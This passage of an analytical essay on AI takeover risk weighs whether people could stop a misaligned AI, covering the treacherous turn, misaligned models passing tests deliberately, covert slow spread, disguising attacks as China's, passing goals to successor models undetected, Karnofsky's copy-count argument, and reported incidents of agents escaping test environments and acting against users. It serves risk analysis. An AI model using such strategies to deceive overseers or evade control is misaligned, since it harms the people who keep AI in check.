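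Strategy games are a cleaner test because both sides are trying to win. In 2022, Meta's Cicero system played 40 online games of Diplomacy against 82 people. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate privately and then all move at once, so Cicero's opponents could adapt by lying, switching alliances and ganging up on a leader. Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

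But the players didn't know that one of them was a machine. They could resist Cicero as a rival but had no reason to look for weaknesses specific to AI. The game also had fixed rules and ended after a few hours.

Researchers have looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the new program. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned the winning strategy and beat a version of KataGo in 14 of 15 games. When developers trained Go programs to resist this strategy, researchers found new ways to beat them.

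So an AI can be much better than people at something and still lose to them once they find its blind spot. This is probably the best piece of evidence for premise 2. But the researchers had advantages that defenders in a crisis might lack. They had a copy of KataGo, a program to search for its mistakes, and as many games as they wanted, and losing a game did no harm. Someone defending a hospital's computers against an unfamiliar agent has none of these advantages.

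These results make premise 2 plausible as a comparison between an agent's performance with and without opponents, but they don't show that people usually win. Cicero beat most of its opponents, and the customers who beat the shopkeepers would have had no chance against KataGo without help.

### From a passive target to an alert one

The Zero Energy result doesn't show that these models would beat defenders, since nobody was defending the network, but it is still relevant because a faster attack gives defenders less time to notice it. Suppose a security team has a fixed chance of noticing an intruder each hour and always throws it out when it does. If that chance is 5%, an attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, has about a 45% chance of finishing unnoticed (0.95^15.4). An attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, has about an 11% chance. GPT-6.2 Astra would then be about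 four times as likely to succeed against this team, even if it were no better at hiding or at outwitting anyone.

If the hourly chance of detection is 20%, the faster attack succeeds only about 3% of the time. Both figures are illustrative, and nobody knows which would be closer for Zero Energy, since AISI did not include a team to detect the attacks. The models did not have to avoid detection, so they may have done things that would have set off alarms at once. If a defended network had forced them to be careful, they might have taken much longer or found a less noticeable route.

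A passive test can also understate what agents could do to an alert target. Zorz notes AISI's view that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results. At $168 a run, an attacker could also afford to try many organisations and would need only one with inattentive guards. Defenders would then have to stop every attack, which is harder than stopping a particular one.

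Defenders are also using AI to find weaknesses in their own systems. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the UK's science ministry (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes weekly sessions in which officials used leading AI models to search government software for unknown flaws. It also warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of how models perform in real use. This warning applies equally to defence and attack.

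Researchers could measure the effect of live opponents directly by running the same models on the same network with and without a team trying to stop them, then comparing success rates. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether the effect was shrinking. The published results described here don't allow these comparisons. They show rapid improvement on unguarded networks between April and December 2026, but the trials with people who could respond tested different models on different tasks in different years. Persuasion experiments involve people who can argue back, but those people are not usually trying to shut the chatbot down.

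### Two judgements of the present risk

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by a large international group of experts, concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. According to the summary in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, AI would still have to get much better at planning long-term without human help, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down.

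An AI that hides, evades oversight or resists shutdown is acting against people trying to stop it. It may not face such opposition when planning or gaining access, and the 2026 results show the clearest progress in those two areas. The report appeared in February, two months before any model had finished even The Last Ones. One of its reasons for reassurance was that agents lost track of long tasks and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. Runs of 15 or 42 hours on Zero Energy weaken that reason considerably, at least when no one is opposing the agent.

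More recently, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or training methods. They were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

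METR's explanation matters more for the adversarial bound than its verdict. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough, each more capable model requires a new assessment, whereas a risk kept low by people who reliably catch and stop misbehaving models might stay low as the models improved, provided the people improved too. METR has already found one sign of change. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

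## Acting before people can respond

An AI might avoid human opposition through surprise, by acting before anyone is resisting, or through speed, by finishing before people's resistance can stop it. A burglar can similarly avoid the police by dressing as a cleaner, so that nobody calls them, or by leaving before they arrive.

Surprise stops helping once people realise what is happening, so an AI that relies on it alone must then win any remaining fights. Speed still helps after that, but less against people who have prepared. People guard against surprise by looking for warning signs, and against speed by deciding in advance who will switch off which systems.

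### The treacherous turn

The best-known account of a surprise attack by an AI is Bostrom's treacherous turn. A misaligned AI that understood its position would expect its developers to retrain it or shut it down if they discovered its goals. It would therefore do best by behaving well while it was too weak to stop them. Once it expected to win, it would attack without warning.

In Bostrom's story, careful developers test an AI in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep it from doing harm. The AI cooperates and shows good judgement. The developers make a few adjustments, get even better results and release it. Their experience supports the decision, because until then smarter systems have been safer. But a misaligned AI that is smart enough to understand the test's purpose will pass it too, and from then on more intelligence makes it more dangerous.

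Passing a test is evidence that an AI is safe only if a misaligned AI would be more likely to fail it. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their AI is misaligned, and it then passes ten tests that a safe AI would always pass. If a misaligned AI would fail each test half the time, the ten passes should lower their estimate to about 0.01%. If a misaligned AI would recognise every test and pass on purpose, their estimate should stay at 10% however many tests the AI passes.

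The AI need not have been lying all along. One that wants to please its customers might serve them honestly for years, because it has no better way to please them, and then gain the means to drug them. Anyone who searched for signs of deception before that point would find none.

The turn requires very good judgement, because the AI has to know when it has become strong enough, and that depends on how people would react to something that has never happened before. An AI that overestimates itself will attack too early and warn everyone. An AI might even knowingly attack before it was strong enough if it expected its chances to get worse with time, which is the reason Sotala gives. Less capable systems would also try before more capable ones did, and they would be easier to defeat.

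### From not fighting to fighting

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, doubts that such early failures would let people stop a takeover before it began. He compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, which also have warning signs, but where people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to succeed together.

A well-known example from sociology shows why the timing is so hard to predict. A hundred angry people stand in a square. The first will riot whatever the others do, the second will riot if one other person does, the third if two do, and so on. All 100 riot. If the only difference were that the second person waited for two others instead of one, the first person would riot alone. A police officer who interviewed both crowds beforehand would have found them almost identical.

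AI agents might change even more abruptly than this crowd if most of them were copies of one model, since they would tend to reach the same conclusion at the same moment. But developers can study an AI in ways that no government can study its citizens. They can test it in thousands of invented situations, including ones where rebellion seems likely to work. These tests help only as long as people can tell from the AI's behaviour what it would do in a real situation. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from AISI, found that many of the properties that allow people to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some of them faster than expected.

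### Hiding is a contest too

A sceptic can reply that surprise doesn't remove human opposition. An AI that has to stay hidden is already in a contest with everyone looking for warning signs, and it has to keep winning for as long as it hides.

In the ten-step plan from the first section, the AI's chance of success rose from 11% to 54% when it faced no opposition at eight of the steps. This assumes that nobody discovers the plan. If each of the eight secret steps also carries a 5% chance that someone discovers the plan and ends it, the overall chance of success falls to 36%. If the chance of discovery is 20% per step, it falls to 9%, slightly below the 11% the AI would have had by fighting in the open.

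A large number of misaligned AIs would also be less likely to all stay hidden. If each of 100 systems independently had a 5% chance of giving itself away, there would be about a 0.6% chance that none of them did. Discovering one would give people a reason to look for the others, even though it wouldn't identify them.

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents tried to hide what they had done. These agents were clearly not the patient schemers of Bostrom's story, since they were caught. But a patient schemer wouldn't appear in such a list, so we can't use the list to estimate how many there are.

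People also have to know what to do with a warning. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs are best, and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Companies might avoid setting a threshold because of the expense. Shutting down a major AI service after each of METR's 44 incidents would have been extremely expensive, and none of them was the start of a takeover. But without a threshold, people may treat the start of a takeover like the incidents before it.

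People looking for warning signs are also short of time. Some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time to study models before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Verma argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that people's ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do. AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, but Verma says people can't contain a problem they haven't detected.

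Still, people did act on those incidents. OpenAI called the break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot" for itself and the world. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own agents took action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around the start of October, after a first round of security improvements. Adaptive opposition worked here as the sceptic expects, but AISI could pause its tests without asking anyone to give up a product they relied on. It would be much harder to act on a warning that called for switching off a popular AI system for a year.

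### Robot Insurgency

Once an attack has begun, people still have to work out who is behind it. Researchers at RAND rehearsed this problem in 2025 with an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs over two months, each with a different group of 11 to 14 people. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Everyone in the fourth group had worked in government, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts.

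Each run lasted two hours. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible.

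In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories. They haven't communicated with anyone, and nobody knows their goals.

The players found that the right response depended almost entirely on who was behind the attack. If it was China, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, the players wanted a broad international coalition that might include China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming also pushed the players towards more aggressive options.

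A wrong guess about who launched the attack could be worse than the attack itself. If the United States blamed China and the two countries went to war, millions of people might die without the AI having to defeat anyone. An AI that understood this could try to make its attack look like China's.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. Players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might control, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But in all four runs they doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or which infrastructure to unplug first, so they started from the government's general list of critical sectors.

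The government would also need help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since an AI that controls a machine's software might ignore an order to shut down. Two groups discussed what this would involve and raised concerns about security and civil rights.

The players found other gaps. They had no good way to counterattack a rogue AI, and their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They wanted a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI, and it would have to be in place before the crisis. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications networks everyone needed to organise a response. Two groups couldn't agree on what to ask of the public. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying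 dangerous machines, and others feared they would destroy machines needed for the recovery.

Many players thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. RAND's designers had written both the worldwide spread and the week's delay into the scenario, so the players' view isn't evidence that a real AI would be unstoppable. Such exercises show how officials reason and which powers they find they lack, but not what an AI could do. Smith and colleagues suggest that players in future exercises might be able to identify the attacker quickly, which would help show how much the lost week matters.

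### How long attribution took in practice

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real example of the same delay. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's models began to escape from their test environment on July 9. They then carried out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, or roughly one every 12 seconds. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, a security alert prompted OpenAI to investigate on July 19, and OpenAI realised on July 20 that its own models were responsible. That was 11 days after the escape began, and Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

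OpenAI owned the models and could search its own records, advantages that a government might lack in a crisis. But nobody had died, so the search for the culprit was less urgent than it would be after 26 deaths. The models were also only trying to get the answers to a test. An AI trying to stay unidentified might have done more to mislead investigators.

METR has called for AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigations. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. People could learn from one incident before the next, but the findings would come far too late to guide the response to an attack in progress.

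### The race between spread and response

A week's delay matters more if the AI spreads quickly. If it starts with N compromised computers and the number doubles every d hours, it will have N × 2^(t/d) after t hours. The table shows two invented cases, both starting with 100 computers.

| Time since the start | Doubling every 6 hours | Doubling every day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,600 | 200 |
| 2 days | 25,600 | 400 |
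| 3 days | 409,600 | 800 |
| 5 days | about 105 million | 3,200 |
| 7 days | about 27 billion | 12,800 |

A security operation might cope with 12,800 compromised computers, but 27 billion is more than three for every person alive. The result depends on t and d only through their ratio, so halving the response time helps defenders as much as making the AI take twice as long to double its computers. If they respond to the faster AI after two days instead of seven, they face 25,600 compromised computers.

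Defenders also have to recover computers faster than the AI takes new ones. An AI that doubles its number of computers daily will shrink if defenders recover more than half of them each day. One that doubles every six hours grows 16-fold in a day, so defenders would have to recover about 94% of its computers each day just to keep it from growing.

In practice, the spread would slow down long before it reached 27 billion. An AI that relies on a particular weakness will run out of computers that have it. If a million computers have the weakness, the faster AI would take over nearly all of them in a little over three days and then need another way in. Many of the devices it takes over would be of limited use. A doorbell camera, for example, can pass on messages but can't run a large AI model. Copying a large model to suitable computers also takes time, and their owners may notice that the machines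 have become slow or expensive to run.

Spreading fast also makes an AI easier to detect. An AI that breaks into ten computers a day might escape notice for months, but one that breaks into thousands an hour probably won't. A careful AI would therefore spread slowly while hidden and speed up only when discovery no longer mattered. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects it. In the arithmetic above, such an AI would start the race with a million computers instead of 100.

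### Three emergency measures

If people lost this race, governments might consider desperate measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States could conceivably take quickly and alone, with worldwide effect. It assumes that the AI poses an imminent and catastrophic threat and has spread around the world or soon will.

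The first is an electromagnetic pulse, which the United States would produce by exploding nuclear warheads high above the ground. The pulse would create voltages in wires and circuits high enough to destroy some electronics. But buildings weaken the pulse, and one with metal walls and no windows would reduce it tenfold. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering an area the size of the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150.

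Other nuclear powers might mistake these explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. People would also lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight, while an AI with shielded machines or backup copies might recover. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable. If people knew where the AI was running, they would probably do better to cut the power there.

The second measure is to shut down the internet, so that the AI can't spread further or coordinate its copies. Disrupting the way networks direct traffic to each other would require control of many companies outside the United States. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks easier, because American organisations run most of its central servers. But stored copies of the addresses would keep much of the system working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the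 numerical addresses directly.

Vermeer thinks people couldn't physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to help, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Disabling the most important ones could disrupt most traffic, but not all of it. At best, any of these approaches would contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the computers it had taken, and organise that work without the internet.

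The third measure is to release specialised AI against the rogue one. Vermeer considers two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it. People might lose control of either kind, and restrictions meant to prevent this might leave their AI too weak to win. But the defenders' AI could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to rely on machines it had broken into. Vermeer judges this measure more likely to work than the other two, but still highly speculative.

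The study therefore offers little hope of a reliable last resort, partly because it leaves out local measures and anything that requires long negotiation with other countries. Vermeer argues that governments would have more options if they had planned together before the crisis. They would also have more options if they acted early, since a government that found a rogue AI while it was running in three known data centres could cut off their electricity.

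### Physical steps take longer

Even an AI that nobody could remove from the internet would have to affect the physical world to kill people or rule them. Software can copy itself a thousand times in the time one delivery takes. Physical work is slower because materials have to arrive and machines have to run, and mistakes are harder to undo. A factory that makes 1,000 drones a day would take nearly three years to make a million, however fast the AI running it thinks.

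Faster thinking therefore helps less than one might expect. If a plan takes 100 days, ten for planning and 90 for building and shipping, an AI that plans a thousand times faster still needs just over 90 days. People have those 90 days to notice the orders, the lorries and the electricity use. Weisiger's argument that an army can fight only as fast as it can replace its machines applies here too.

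This delay protects people only from things the AI still has to build. In RAND's scenario the agents killed people in Los Angeles by taking over machines that were already there. The more vehicles, robots and power stations people connect to computer networks, the more damage an attacker can do at the speed of software.

An AI could also do the slow work first. It might spend two years paying ordinary contractors to build what it needed, with nobody resisting because the work didn't seem hostile. It would then need to act quickly only in the last few hours.

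## Building strength before any contest begins

An AI that prepares during a peaceful period can also become so strong that it is almost certain to win once people resist. In the ten-step plan from the first section, an AI with an 80% chance of winning each contested step succeeds about 11% of the time. If growth raises that chance to 99%, the AI succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), even though the plan has just as many contested steps. Greater numbers may be enough even if the AI becomes no cleverer, as they are in the guessing game for an attacker who can use both roads at once.

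### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* sets out a version of this argument that doesn't need superintelligence. He supposes that AI can do roughly what a person working remotely can do, and that for some reason the AI systems cooperate to overthrow humanity. The argument then has five steps:

1. A company trains a human-level AI, which takes an enormous amount of computing power.
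2. The company uses the same computers to run the AI. Running one copy takes so little power compared with training that there is room for several hundred million copies for about a year.
3. The copies earn money, which pays for more hardware and so for more copies. Some of them also find ways to run on less computing power.
4. Some copies obtain property and servers that people can't easily shut down.
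5. From there, they build or take over enough military equipment to defeat everyone else.

The figure in step 2 comes from dividing the computation needed to train a human-level AI by the computation needed to run one copy. Karnofsky assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations per second. This gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years. In his comparison, this workforce would be more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

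The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If training took a tenth as much computing power and each copy needed ten times as much, the same division would give about three million copies. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, adjusted them for the AI arriving early, and thought a later arrival would only make the number larger. A company might spend nearly all its money on training and have little left to run copies, but if it could raise that much for a speculative project, it could probably raise as much again once the project had worked.

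People would carry out steps 1 to 3 willingly, because AI that does useful work is profitable. The AI would first run into difficulty at step 4, because most large servers are in a few places, and people who realised what was happening could shut them down or attack them. Karnofsky suggests that the copies might recruit human allies to buy property for them, or might take over a company's servers while still appearing to do the company's work. The copies could spread across several sites, some underground. Once a site had enough weapons, people might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

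Keeping the number of AI systems low would not necessarily prevent them from building strength. Even if companies ran only a few human-level systems, the world would still be full of computers that could run more. One escaped system could break into some servers, copy itself, earn money and rent more servers. To outsiders, it might look like an ordinary trading firm.

### How many copies could run now

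Researchers have since made estimates from real hardware. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI could run about seven million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It estimated that OpenAI's models produced 19 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). A person thinks at about 240,000 tokens per working day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a day's worth of software tasks, which suggests only 2.4 million to 24 million people. The seven million figure combines the two methods and covers only tasks that AI could already do.

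A year later, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimated how much hardware the whole industry could make from 2025 through 2027, based on projected shipments of the memory chips that limit production. That hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best models of October 2026. Because agents don't sleep or take weekends off, they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

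So hardware for roughly Karnofsky's number of copies may exist almost a decade before the date he assumed, though spread across the industry rather than at one company. AI agents don't yet perform at the human level his argument requires. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The hardware also has many owners, who mostly use it to serve customers. A misaligned AI running on 1% of it would have a workforce equivalent to 1.4 million to 7 million people.

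Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. An AI with a fixed budget could therefore buy about 13 times as much work of the same quality after a year. But some of that saving comes from newer models, which might not share the older AI's goals.

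### Research that nobody resists

AI could also grow stronger by improving AI itself, which is probably the most important area where nobody would resist it. A company that asks AI agents to improve its models wants them to succeed. The task also involves no opponent who adapts to the researcher's methods, so a training method that works on Monday will still work on Tuesday.

Progress in AI is often easy to check as well, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Developers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. A critic, Cindy Wu, thinks that most of the work is defining a measure that an AI can't game. Patel replies that predicting unseen text has been the basis of progress in the first stage of training, and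 that methods invented for one narrow purpose often prove useful everywhere. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve translation.

Patel also paid for a comparison of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, and agents could plausibly take over that work.

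Wu's objection is stronger when applied to safety. Researchers can score a model on unseen text, but they have no equally simple way to measure whether its goals are safe. Agents might therefore speed up research on ability more than research on alignment.

This may already be happening at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on the benchmarks used, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that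 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

If AI really has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's ability depends on its software and the computing power used to train it, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Software research needs labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, its speed grows with the square root of labour, so labour would have to increase four- to ninefold. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about tenfold.

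Others explain the same acceleration differently. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had good reason to buy more computing power for experiments as its researchers became more productive. Counting this extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread continued since that year, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length. Anthropic may have had the same boost a year later. This would be reassuring, because a company can adopt a new kind of training only once, whereas AI that improves AI might keep speeding up.

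### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. Its loss measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of pᵢ, the loss over N tokens is:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

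A model that always predicted the right token with certainty would have a loss of zero. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures back to GPT-3.5 in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he concedes that publishing them shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but thinks the industry's need for shared safety measures is more urgent.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it (e^0.156 ≈ 1.17).

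This doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the gains in that period came from later stages of training. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The Swedish site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that broader measures of capability don't show a matching jump in 2026. METR tentatively attributes this gap to differences in how much models gain from producing more tokens.

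The acceleration may also have an ordinary cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research and spare computing power all at once. If so, progress will slow once OpenAI has caught up. The record shows that progress on an uncontested task can speed up abruptly, but not that AI caused it.

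Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects less. In an interview with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years, in which AI would keep improving AI on a fixed stock of computers, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the path of AI, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. But even a 10–20% chance matters when the result might be a catastrophe, and Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the world needs a plan.

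Their disagreement depends largely on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold research back. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest versions of the view that it would, because extra labour has already sped up progress a good deal. But the shortage could still start to matter later, and Davidson considers runaway improvement far from inevitable.

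Research may also be hard to divide among millions of copies. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* suggests that this limit could delay a takeoff even after AI does all the research. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, a thousand copies can finish it only 9.9 times as fast as one copy, and a million copies only ten times as fast.

### From better software to a decisive lead

Faster research could turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage, one big enough for world domination. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival when its AI begins to make ten years of progress in six months. By the time the rival's AI can do the same, the rival is ten years behind. The rival can then speed up too, so the leader's advantage may last only a few months unless the leader uses it.

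The leader would still need factories, electricity and materials, so it would face the same physical delays as any other attacker. New weapons usually also need physical tests. Even the computers would take time. Li and Bye's projections depend on memory chips, and building new data centres could cause further delays. At the present rate, the world's computing capacity would not quite double during those six months.

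The AI could get around some of these limits by using existing hardware better. If it found a way to run on half the computing power, it could run twice as many copies on the same chips. A lead in software would also help immediately with hacking, because the targets already exist and an attack needs no factory. Ruling the world by force would probably take longer, because it would need many machines or people willing to cooperate.

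### Growth that people can see and stop

Sceptics can object that growth on this scale would be obvious and would depend on people who could end it. Suppose an AI secretly rents computers for $1 million a month and doubles its spending every month. After ten months it would be spending about $1 billion a month. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the AI would be buying almost a third as much as Anthropic. Someone would try to find out who the customer was. The AI couldn't easily rely on spare computers either. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than supply.

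A hidden AI might not need to grow so large. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that having GPT-5 do an hour's worth of human programming costs $1 to $10. At those prices, $1 million a month would buy the work of 600 to 6,000 full-time programmers, at least on tasks the model can do. That would be enough for a formidable hacking group, though not for an army.

An AI could avoid the problem by growing in the open. Everyone can see AI companies buying chips and building data centres, and investors and customers pay them to do it. To resist this growth, people would also have to believe that it was dangerous and agree to give up the benefits, at a time when businesses and governments may be coming to depend on AI.

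Because people own the hardware, they have an important advantage: they can inspect a misaligned AI's work, compare it with that of other models, and throw it away. If the AI helps train a more capable model, that model may have different goals and simply replace it. To benefit, the AI would have to pass on its own goals without the developers noticing. So even if AI in general can become more capable through research without a contest, any particular AI that wants to take over may still face one when it tries to pass on its goals.

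### Rivals with AI of their own

A hundred million hostile copies would be less frightening if other companies and governments ran a billion friendly ones. This is Barak's balance of power again, and it is the most hopeful objection to Karnofsky's argument. Karnofsky replies that such a balance wouldn't help if the AI systems preferred to cooperate with each other against people, because people would then face the combined strength of all AI, no matter how many companies owned it.

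It is unclear whether AI systems from different developers would cooperate. Developers use similar data and methods, so their systems might have similar goals and might all gain from ending human control. But two systems that each want most of the world's computers are rivals, even if they are otherwise alike. Each would also have reason to doubt the other's promises. If one developer's systems all have the same goals while another's are loyal to people, the loyal systems might well expose the plot.

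Fast research threatens the balance even without cooperation, because a rival whose AI is ten years behind isn't much protection. Theft could close the gap. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects that powerful systems, or the techniques for building them, might leak or be stolen if a company tried to hold them back. But if the stolen system is misaligned, both sides will be running an AI with the same bad goals.

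Rival AIs might also attack each other before they attack people. The fighting could reveal their intentions and destroy some of their hardware, giving governments a chance to shut down the survivors. A weaker AI might ask people for help. But people would be living among the power grids and networks that the AIs were fighting over. In the 18th century, Britain and France fought for North America, with Native nations as allies on both sides. The rivalry gave those nations some bargaining power, but they lost a great deal of land after Britain won.

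### A weakness in every copy

A hundred million copies of one model are much less varied than a hundred million people. The Go strategy that beat KataGo would have worked just as well against a million copies of it. Suppose defenders have 20 ideas for stopping an AI, each with an independent 10% chance of working. There is about an 88% chance that at least one idea works (1 − 0.9²⁰), and an idea that works on one copy works on all of them. If the defenders instead faced ten unrelated models, with the same odds against each, their chance of stopping all ten would be about 27%.

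Developers may also have a copy of the AI they are fighting. They could run it on an isolated computer and test it thousands of times to see what confuses it, which no general can do with an enemy commander. The AI could prepare for this by searching itself for weaknesses first. It could also warn its other copies as soon as one met a new countermeasure, or change itself so much that the developers' copy was out of date.

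The more the AI's copies differ, the more likely they are to have different goals, and the harder it becomes to keep them working together. People could exploit a flaw that similar copies share, or disagreements among different ones. Finding either takes time, so these approaches would help most in a long conflict or if people had done the work beforehand.

### Choosing whether to allow the growth

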